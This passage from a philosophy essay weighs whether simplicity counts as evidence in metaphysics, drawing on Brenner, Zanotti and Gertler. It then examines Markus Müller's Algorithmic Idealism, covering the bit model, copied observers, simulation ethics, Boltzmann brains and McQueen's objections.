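Andrew Brenner, in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics* (2017), agrees that there is no good general argument that simpler metaphysical theories are more likely to be true, but he thinks the same is true of scientific theories. Since most of us trust simplicity in science anyway, he argues that it would be arbitrary not to trust it in metaphysics unless we can point to a relevant difference.

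One possible difference between science and metaphysics is that scientists can test their theories. Brenner replies that testing never rules out all theories but one, because infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data. For example, you can save any refuted theory by adding that gremlins make it look false. Scientists don't refute this addition by experiment, and Brenner thinks we reject it because it is needlessly complicated.

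Brenner's most useful example comes from particle physics. In the 1930s, physicists studying a kind of radioactive decay found that some energy and half a unit of spin were missing. They posited one unseen particle, the neutrino, with spin 1/2. Two particles with spin 1/4 each would have accounted for the missing spin equally well. The philosopher Alan Baker suggested that the single-particle theory is better because it explains why nobody finds a spin-1/4 particle by itself. Brenner answers that the rival theory can include a law that such particles always come in pairs. The rival then fits the observations just as well, and he sees no way to reject it except by appealing to simplicity.

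The law of pairs looks similar to the dualist's laws linking brains to experiences. If physicists can count the complexity of the law of pairs against the two-particle theory, perhaps materialists can count the dualist's laws against dualism. Huemer could reply that a law of pairs is only one of many ways in which two such particles might have behaved, so the theory that includes it starts with a low probability. This seems a good answer for the neutrino, but it doesn't help materialists against dualists, because the materialist's particular identities are also one set among many.

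Brenner's charge of arbitrariness therefore depends on why we trust simplicity in science. If we trust it only because simple theories make sharper predictions, we have a principled reason to use the razor for the lamp but not for the mind-body problem. If trusting simplicity is a starting point that we can't justify by anything deeper, as Brenner suspects, he is right that this trust is hard to confine to science. He also thinks that without it we might have to be sceptics about other minds and the external world. Vogel's reply to the sceptic, for example, relies on simplicity.

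Even if Brenner is right, materialists gain little against cosmic idealism, the simplest form of idealism. His principle would favour the simpler theory, other things being equal, but materialism and cosmic idealism are about equally simple if both can account for our minds. The principle would count against phenomenalism and Oppy's version of idealism, which are both more complicated.

### Is it safer to believe less?

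Another way to defend parsimony is to treat it as modesty. The more a theory claims, the more chances it has to be wrong. Giacomo Zanotti argued in 2021 that this is the most promising way to justify treating parsimony as evidence in metaphysics, but that modesty doesn't favour materialism over dualism.

It helps to write the theories out. Let *P* be the claim that there are fundamental physical properties, and *M* the claim that there are fundamental mental ones. *P* alone can't be less probable than *P* ∧ *M*, because *P* is true whenever both are. But materialism isn't *P* alone. Ignoring other possible kinds of property, the three views are:

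- Materialism: *P* ∧ ¬*M*
- Dualism: *P* ∧ *M*
- Idealism: ¬*P* ∧ *M*

None of these theories follows from another, so we can't rank them by asking which makes fewer claims. Sober points out in *Parsimony* that parsimony is obviously linked to probability when one hypothesis includes all of another's claims and adds more. The link is much less obvious when the hypotheses contradict each other, as materialism and dualism do. The modest course is to accept *P* and say nothing about *M*.

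Sober calls the advice to say nothing the "razor of silence", and the advice to deny what we don't need the "razor of denial". Uriah Kriegel has argued that modesty supports only silence, while metaphysicians usually want denial. Brenner objects that scientists deny things too. Biologists say that all known living things share an ancestor, and they reject theories with several unrelated ancestors rather than suspending judgement. This is true, but biologists have a better reason than modesty. The many traits that living things share are much more probable if they all descend from one ancestor than if they descend from several unrelated ones. Materialists would need a reason of that kind to deny *M*.

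So would idealists who want to deny *P*. Kastrup's argument about epistemic cost, that we know mind directly and only infer matter, is less modest than it sounds. Materialists and dualists agree that we know directly that there are experiences. It is a further claim that experience is fundamental, and another that nothing else is. Berkeley was modest in calling the belief in bodies precarious, but not in denying that there was any matter.

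However, a lack of evidence sometimes justifies disbelief rather than silence. As Velasco points out, someone who buys a ticket in a large, fair lottery has no more evidence against that ticket than against any other, but should still expect it to lose. Someone who thought fundamental mental properties very improbable from the start could disbelieve in them on similar grounds. But they would need an argument for that low starting probability. We have one for the lottery because we know roughly how many tickets there are.

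### What if introspection misleads us?

Gertler has a separate objection to materialists such as Katalin Balog and Robert Howell. They think Mary gains substantial new knowledge when she leaves her room, because nobody can know what red is like without direct acquaintance with it. They also admit that physical theory can't fully explain this knowledge. They remain materialists because they think acquaintance makes experience *seem* more than physical when it isn't.

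Gertler argues that if these materialists also appeal to parsimony, they have to assume that the physical is a single kind, or at least a fairly uniform group of kinds. Physicists already recognise several basic kinds of thing and may need more to explain dark matter. If these kinds differ from one another as deeply as any of them differs from experience, materialism is only slightly more parsimonious than dualism, which adds one more kind to a long list. To claim a big advantage, materialists must assume that the difference between the physical and the non-physical is especially deep. But we distinguish the two using concepts that come from how we detect things, through their effects in space and time.

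Materialists who accept acquaintance therefore have to put great trust in the concepts we get from perception while saying that those we get from introspection are deeply misleading. Gertler doesn't claim that this is impossible to justify, or that materialism isn't more parsimonious. A materialist could point out that physical concepts have helped people make extraordinarily accurate predictions. That is a good reason to trust those concepts for prediction, but a weaker reason to think that everything they apply to belongs to one basic kind.

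Gertler's argument is about dualism, but idealists need a similar assumption. Idealism is only as economical as it sounds if the similarities between a cosmic mind's experiences and ours matter more than all the differences, and idealists have only their own experiences to judge this by. One advantage they have over the materialists Gertler criticises is that they needn't say either source of concepts misleads us. A realist idealist can accept that introspection shows what experience is like and that physics correctly describes how the world behaves.

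## Can physics start from observers instead of a world?

Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity is evidence that a metaphysical theory is true. The physicist Markus Müller's theory, Algorithmic Idealism, makes simplicity part of a law of nature. Given a complete description of an observer at one moment, the law gives the probability of each state the observer could be in next, without referring to a physical world. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) proves that, in a simplified version of the theory, observers governed by this law can come to seem part of an orderly world.

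### What should a copied person expect?

In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) imagines a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a simulated world. The patient asks whether they will really wake up there. The doctor, a physicalist, replies that a human being exists now, a computer will run a simulation later, and there is nothing else to be uncertain about. No experiment could settle the question for anyone else, because the simulated person would report having woken up whether or not the patient had.

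Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, describe a general limitation they call Restriction A. Physical theories can't always give joint probabilities for what every observer will see, and sometimes they can't determine what even one observer should expect. Physicists met this problem in versions of a thought experiment that Eugene Wigner published in 1961, about a friend who makes a quantum measurement. Jones and Müller argue that the same problem arises without quantum mechanics if people can be copied. Suppose a machine duplicates the woman in the park while she sleeps, and one copy wakes in a red room and the other in a blue one. Even a complete physical description of both copies wouldn't determine which colour she should expect to see.

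A materialist can agree with the doctor that there is no further fact. Müller finds this absurd, because the patient will experience one thing or another after the procedure. But that assumes there is a single person who will have a single experience, which a materialist may doubt in such cases.

### Patterns without a place

The theory starts from self states. A self state is an abstract pattern that completely describes a first person at one moment, including experiences, memories and information the person isn't aware of. The woman's self state leaves out the craters on the far side of the Moon, unless she has seen a photograph of them. McQueen and Müller give two postulates, which are roughly these:

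- *Self states.* There is a countably infinite set of patterns that one can be at any given moment. Everything there is to say about a first person at that moment, including their past and future, depends only on which pattern it is.
- *State transition.* Whoever is in self state *x* now will be in another self state next. Which one is a matter of chance, and the chances are those that a universal method of induction would give on the basis of *x*.

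A method of induction extends past regularities into the future, and a universal one succeeds in a very wide range of possible worlds. The chances are objective and don't depend on what anyone believes. In Müller's example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a large chance of falling even if it can't have beliefs.

Many materialists would accept that a person is a pattern, but they would add that the pattern exists in a particular brain at a particular place. Müller denies that it has such a location and calls each of us an "unembedded pattern". On his view, if two brains represent the woman's self state exactly, there is no hidden fact about which one she is, just as there is no fact about whether the number five is really the fingers of the left hand or the right. Since she isn't located in a brain, changes in a brain can't be the fundamental explanation of why one of her states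 follows another, so the transition law has to explain this directly.

McQueen and Müller admit that the theory doesn't fit neatly under idealism. Self states are mathematical objects, neither mental nor material, much like the concepts from which Moore built his world in 1899. Most self states don't describe anything conscious. Müller calls the theory idealism because it takes first-person states as fundamental and derives physical worlds from them. By Chalmers's definition, it is idealism only if self states count as mental. It is closer to idealism in rejecting a fundamental external world. Hoffman also starts from a mathematical model of observers, but he claims that all of his observers are conscious.

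### From coin tosses to chances

To prove anything, Müller needed an exact version of the postulates, and he constructed one that he now calls the bit model. Each self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s, and each transition adds one digit, or bit. Someone in state 0110 will next be in state 01100 or 01101. If *b* is the new bit, its chance is

P(*b*|*x*) = P(*xb*) / P(*x*).

For example, if P(0110) were 0.08 and P(01101) were 0.06, the chance that the next bit is 1 would be 0.75.

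P is the algorithmic probability of a string, which comes from the theory of computation. One can build it up as follows:

1. Take a universal machine, an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer. It reads its input one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, without erasing anything.
2. Choose the input by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the input begins with a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ.
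3. Add up these chances for all the programs that make the output begin with *x*, counting each program only up to the point where *x* is complete. The total, M(*x*), is the chance that random input produces *x* or something that starts with *x*.
4. The machine may write *x* and then never write anything more, so M(*x*0) and M(*x*1) can add up to less than M(*x*). P is M rescaled so that the chances of the two possible next bits add up to 1.

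Strings with short programs are therefore much more probable. A few instructions are enough to print a million zeros, but the shortest program for the results of a thousand coin tosses will probably have to list them, which takes about a thousand bits. The chance of generating that program at random is around 1 in 10³⁰¹, so the million zeros are far more probable even though the string is a thousand times longer. Müller uses the machine only to define the probabilities and doesn't think that one is running anywhere.

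Suppose that an observer's state consists of *n* ones. A program that prints ones for ever has a fixed length, whatever *n* is. A program that prints *n* ones and then a zero has to specify *n*, which for most numbers takes about log₂ *n* bits. The chance that the next bit is 0 is therefore roughly

2^(−log₂ *n*) = 1/*n*,

leaving aside a constant factor. After about a thousand ones, it is usually of the order of one in a thousand, and after about a million ones, one in a million. The chance is higher when *n* is unusually easy to describe, as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is, because a short program can then specify where the ones stop. But in general, the longer a simple pattern has lasted, the more likely it is to continue.

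### What the bit model leaves open

These probabilities depend on which universal machine we choose. Any universal machine can imitate another if given a suitable translation program, so the probabilities that two machines assign to a string differ by at most a constant factor, however long the string is. But that factor can be enormous. Müller admits that for any particular self state, one can find a machine that makes the chance of a 1 almost anything between zero and one. He therefore counts something as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine, as long as we keep to the one we chose.

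Müller thinks nature itself may not fix exact probabilities. His theory gives a family of probability assignments where quantum mechanics gives one, just as quantum mechanics gives probabilities where earlier physics gave definite outcomes. This is consistent, and it has the advantage that swapping all the 0s and 1s makes no difference to the theory. But the theory's firm predictions are about long runs, so it can't give a definite probability to the dying patient, who will go through the scan once.

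The bit model also assumes that observers never forget. Bits are only added, so each state contains every earlier state. Müller adopted this assumption because it allowed him to use existing theorems, and he is looking for a model without it. In the theory, every self state has a successor, so nobody's sequence of states ends at death. Because the bit model rules out forgetting, a man hit by a meteorite would go on to some further state and remember everything. Müller thinks the memory is probably an artefact of the model, and that if forgetting were allowed, the process might more or less start again.

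### How a world appears

Let *W* be a world that a computer program could simulate, including any random events in it, and suppose that something in *W*, such as a brain, represents the woman's self state as it changes. *W* then gives its own probabilities, μ, for her next bits. Let K be the length of the shortest program that generates μ. Müller proved that, with probability at least 2^−K,

P(*b*|*x*₁…*x*ₙ) − μ(*b*|*x*₁…*x*ₙ) → 0 as *n* → ∞.

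In other words, there is at least this probability that her chances will get closer and closer to what they would be if she were part of *W*. The proof combines two known results:

1. If a sequence of bits really does come from μ, then predictions made with P almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. Ray Solomonoff proposed this method of prediction in the 1960s.
2. Random input to the universal machine begins with the shortest program for μ with probability 2^−K, and the output then follows μ. So whatever probability μ gives to a set of sequences, P gives that set at least 2^−K times as much.
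3. By step 1, μ gives probability 1 to the sequences on which the predictions converge. By step 2, P gives them at least 2^−K.

If this happens, she can discover the laws of *W* and use them to explain, for example, a pain in her foot by a falling brick. If she traces *W* back in time, she will tend to find simpler and simpler states, which Müller compares with the Big Bang. On his theory, though, *W* is only a very good way of predicting what will happen to her.

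A simpler world has a higher guaranteed minimum probability. If K is 20, the probability is at least 1 in 1,048,576, and if K is 30, it is at least 1 in 1,073,741,824. The first minimum is 1,024 times the second, but the simpler world isn't necessarily 1,024 times as probable, because either world's true probability could be above its minimum. K also depends on the choice of universal machine, and a different machine could reverse a difference as small as 10 bits. In real cases K would be far larger, since the program has to specify both the laws of the world and where to find the observer in it.

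The theorem doesn't show that an orderly world is *likely*. Müller says he doesn't know whether an observer's chances are certain to converge to those of some computable world, although he suspects that a weaker kind of order always appears. In the 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), Krzysztof Sienicki adds that the theorem is a result about the bit model, not about Algorithmic Idealism in general, and that it doesn't establish that our world is computable. These limits are fair, but the result is still considerable. Müller uses a rule about strings of bits to get something like the shared, lawful world that Berkeley needed God to produce.

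### Who else is in it?

If the woman sees a gardener under the oak, the theory gives two sets of probabilities for what he will experience. Her world *W* gives probabilities for what the man she sees will do and perceive. The transition law gives probabilities for what comes next for whoever is in the self state that his brain represents. A realist takes it for granted that the two agree, but on Müller's theory this needs a proof. If they agree, then when she is almost certain to see him see the sun rise tomorrow, he is almost certain to see it.

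Müller proved that the two sets of probabilities converge as the gardener's state grows, assuming that he survives indefinitely, never forgets and keeps acquiring new bits. The idea is that his state comes to contain so much evidence of *W* that induction from it alone would predict that *W* will continue. In this sense he and the woman share a world. Roughly, this happens if his self state contains much more information than it takes to describe the laws of *W* and pick him out in it, as most people's brains presumably do.

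If his state is much simpler than that, the probabilities can differ, and Müller then calls him a probabilistic zombie. The woman might be 99% likely to see him see the sunrise even though, from his own point of view, his chance of seeing it was only 50%. Unlike Chalmers's zombies, probabilistic zombies may be conscious, and Müller later renamed them "changelings". He has given reasons to expect them in the bit model, but not a full proof.

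Müller's example is a simulated person, Charlie, living in a simple simulated world. Someone outside the simulation puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The figure on the screen will now almost certainly see a rabbit. But Charlie's self state just before the interference was the same as it would have been without it, and the chances of what she experiences next depend only on that state. So she will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit, and the figure on the screen now represents a very unlikely continuation of her.

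Müller rejects the charge of solipsism because all self states exist in the same mathematical sense and none is the only real one. This seems right, but it doesn't fully remove the worry about being alone if a friend's later states can stop representing what the friend was likely to experience.

### Simulated people

The same reasoning leads Müller to reject the inference in Nick Bostrom's simulation argument that you are probably simulated if simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. On Müller's theory, the number of copies doesn't matter. If a perfect simulation runs without any outside influence, there is no fact about whether you are in the simulation or in the world it simulates. The theory implies only that you should expect to see no signs of being simulated, such as the Moon turning into a laughing face.

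Müller also concludes that a closed simulation, one that receives no information from outside, neither creates nor kills anyone, because the simulated world already exists as a mathematical structure and running the program only displays it. So he thinks even running a closed simulation of torture harms nobody, just as watching a documentary about a war doesn't harm the soldiers in it. Open simulations are different because people outside can affect what is likely to happen to those inside. Sienicki objects that a law about which states follow which doesn't settle moral questions without further premises about consciousness and welfare. The objection is reasonable, and acting on Müller's conclusion would take a lot of confidence in the theory.

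Müller tells the dying patient to "be hopeful", but with reservations. The patient is more likely to experience the simulated world if that world is simple, so an elaborate paradise designed for one person probably won't work. The simulated world also exists mathematically whatever the company does, so the patient may not have needed to pay.

### Boltzmann brains

Some cosmological models describe a universe so large or long-lived that random fluctuations sometimes assemble matter into a working brain with false memories of a life on a planet. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. Most would soon disintegrate or perceive chaos. In some of these models, they vastly outnumber brains that evolved.

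Suppose there is one woman on a planet and 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains are in exactly her present state. The usual argument relies on a principle of indifference, which the philosopher Adam Elga defended. Under this principle, people should consider themselves equally likely to be any of the observers indistinguishable from them, so the odds are 10⁹⁰ to 1 that she is a Boltzmann brain. But if she is, she never studied physics and has no reason to trust the cosmology that led her to this conclusion. The physicist Sean Carroll calls such a belief cognitively unstable. Some cosmologists infer that any model with too many Boltzmann brains must be wrong.

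Jones and Müller point out that physics gives at most the number of brains, and that the principle of indifference is an added assumption. Müller drops the principle. On his view, the woman is her self state, which the brain on the planet and all the Boltzmann brains represent equally, so it makes no sense to ask which brain she is. She can still ask whether her next experiences will be ordinary or chaotic, and the transition law makes ordinary ones much more likely, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

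The reason is similar to that for the string of ones. There are a great many possible chaotic futures, but a program that produces an orderly life followed by chaos has to specify when the chaos starts, which makes it longer than one that continues the orderly life. Müller also considers programs that simulate the whole universe and pick out a brain in it. A short program could search for any brain-like fluctuation, but it would be extremely unlikely to find one with exactly her memories. A program that searched for her exact state would have to contain a complete description of that state, so it would be very long. Both kinds of program therefore contribute very little to her chances.

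If Müller is right, cosmologists can't rule out a model by counting its Boltzmann brains. A realist could reach the same conclusion without giving up the external world, by rejecting the principle of indifference and trusting induction. But the realist would have to explain why the woman should ignore 10⁹⁰ brains in her exact position that are about to be wrong. Müller can explain this because, in his theory, induction determines what happens to her and isn't only a rule about what to believe.

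### McQueen's objections

Kelvin McQueen, a realist philosopher, examined the theory with Müller in what they call an adversarial collaboration. McQueen and Müller (2026) describe the method in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*. The critic first states the theory in the strongest form he can, under its defender's supervision, and then develops objections to that version. The defender tries to answer them with what he has already published. The exchange succeeds only if it produces a new, non-obvious defence or an admission that the theory needs something more. McQueen didn't have to defend realism, so the exchange tested only Müller's theory.

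McQueen's main objection is that it isn't clear what the probabilities are probabilities *of*. If the woman has a chance of moving from *x* to *y*, what moves? He presents a dilemma using two accounts of the self from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

If selves exist in addition to self states, as souls might, and jump from one state to another, then there is a definite number of selves. But Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains depended on there being no way to count them. This view also has the odd result that a person could be left without a self. Suppose surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half in a new body, and the patient has a 50% chance of becoming each of the two people. If the patient's self has to jump to one of them, the other has no self, and nobody could tell which. Similarly, if your sister's self jumped to a chaotic state while you were talking to her, you would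 be left talking to nobody.

Suppose instead that a self is just a series of suitably connected self states. Continuity in space and time ordinarily connects a person's states, but unembedded patterns aren't in space or time. Psychological similarity doesn't help much, because many different self states continue your present one. In one you read the next sentence, in another you reread the last sentence, and in another you throw the page away. If we defined a self as always following the most probable transition, nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone, and the patient with the divided brain would have no single most probable successor.

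Müller replies that the theory has no fundamental selves and doesn't need them. Suppose a machine duplicates Alice, then duplicates both copies, and so on for ten rounds, with the two copies seeing different things each time. The result is 1,024 people, all conscious and with memories of being Alice. No fact about the world makes one of them the outcome. The probabilities describe what Alice should rationally expect before the duplication starts. A few of the 1,024 will have seen very untypical sequences and may conclude that the theory is wrong, but Müller says you are unlikely to end up as one of them. He adds that physicists use probabilities successfully in quantum mechanics without agreeing on what they mean.

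This reply doesn't seem to remove the difficulty. Saying that "you are unlikely to end up as one of them" already assumes that *you* end up as one particular person, which is what McQueen wanted explained. The comparison with quantum mechanics is also limited, because physicists can repeat a quantum measurement thousands of times and compare the frequencies with the predicted probabilities, but no outside observer can count how often Alice "became" a particular copy.

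McQueen's other objection is about Boltzmann brains. A self state includes unconscious information. For example, the insect's nervous system may register the edge of the table without the insect being aware of it. The outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might similarly register the chaos around it. Induction from the whole state would then assign a high probability to disintegration, even though everything seemed normal to the brain's owner. Müller could define self states to exclude such information, but that definition would seem chosen to get the answer he wants.

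Müller's answer uses entropy, a measure of disorder. The entropy of two systems together is at most the sum of their separate entropies, S(AB) ≤ S(A) + S(B), and it equals the sum only when neither system carries any information about the other. Nearly all Boltzmann brains arise in surroundings about as disordered as they can be, so they carry almost no information, conscious or unconscious, about those surroundings, while a brain that evolved on a planet carries a great deal. Müller accepts that self states can be misleading, as when someone doesn't know they are in a simulation, but says his argument doesn't depend on ruling such states out.

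This is a good answer to the claim that Boltzmann brains would *usually* register the chaos. But it doesn't tell the woman what to expect when she can't inspect the unconscious part of her own state. For that she needs to know how probable each possible unconscious part is, given what she is aware of, and Müller hasn't yet provided a rule for this.

Both authors agree that two points need more work, though they don't think the postulates have to change. One is the meaning of the transition probabilities, since in general nobody can check them against repeated public experiments. The other is how observers should predict their future when they know only part of their self state.

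### Has the burden moved?

Müller answers the explanatory objection much better than Mill and Pelczar do, because he derives the order in experience from one law, whereas they need a vast number of separate facts. If the woman has walked most of the way round an oak, the shortest program that produces her experiences so far will probably also produce the next view of the oak, so the law makes that view likely.

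But the order comes from the law. If the transition law gave 0 and 1 an even chance at every step, a million ones in a row would not make another one any more likely, and a world would appear only by luck. Observers in the bit model get an orderly world because algorithmic probability favours sequences with short descriptions. The theorem shows how much follows if self states obey this law. Müller chooses algorithmic probability because it uses only the structure of computation, with nothing borrowed from physics, and because it extends a method of prediction that is guaranteed to work in any computable world. These are good reasons to study the law, but they don't explain why self states obey it.

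Realists also have to take something as basic, usually the laws of physics and the universe's initial state, and they can't say why those laws are simple enough to discover. Müller's law, if true, partly explains this. So taking a single law as basic is a real improvement on phenomenalism, and it isn't obviously worse than what realists do.

It is harder to find evidence for Müller's law. Physicists can calculate with the laws of physics and test the results, whereas no computer can calculate algorithmic probability exactly. In ordinary experiments his theory should agree with physics, at least in the long run, so those experiments can't favour it over realism. He hopes that a better model will yield some characteristic features of quantum theory, which would be impressive, but so far he has only a sketch. The theory's most distinctive predictions are about what copied or simulated people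 will experience, and only those people could confirm them, each for themselves. Sienicki asks whether the theory solves the puzzles about observers or only replaces one assumption about self-location with a new basic law. At present it seems to do the latter for Boltzmann brains. Müller replaces the principle of indifference with the transition law, and someone who doesn't already accept that law has little reason to prefer his answer.

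Even complete success would do little to solve the mind-body problem. Müller deliberately doesn't explain why some self states are conscious and others aren't. He says only that if you are conscious, this is a property of your self state. In the bit model, a self state is only a place in a mathematical structure. Chalmers argued that physical structure alone can't explain what it is like to see green, and anyone convinced by that argument has just as much reason to doubt that a string of bits can explain it.
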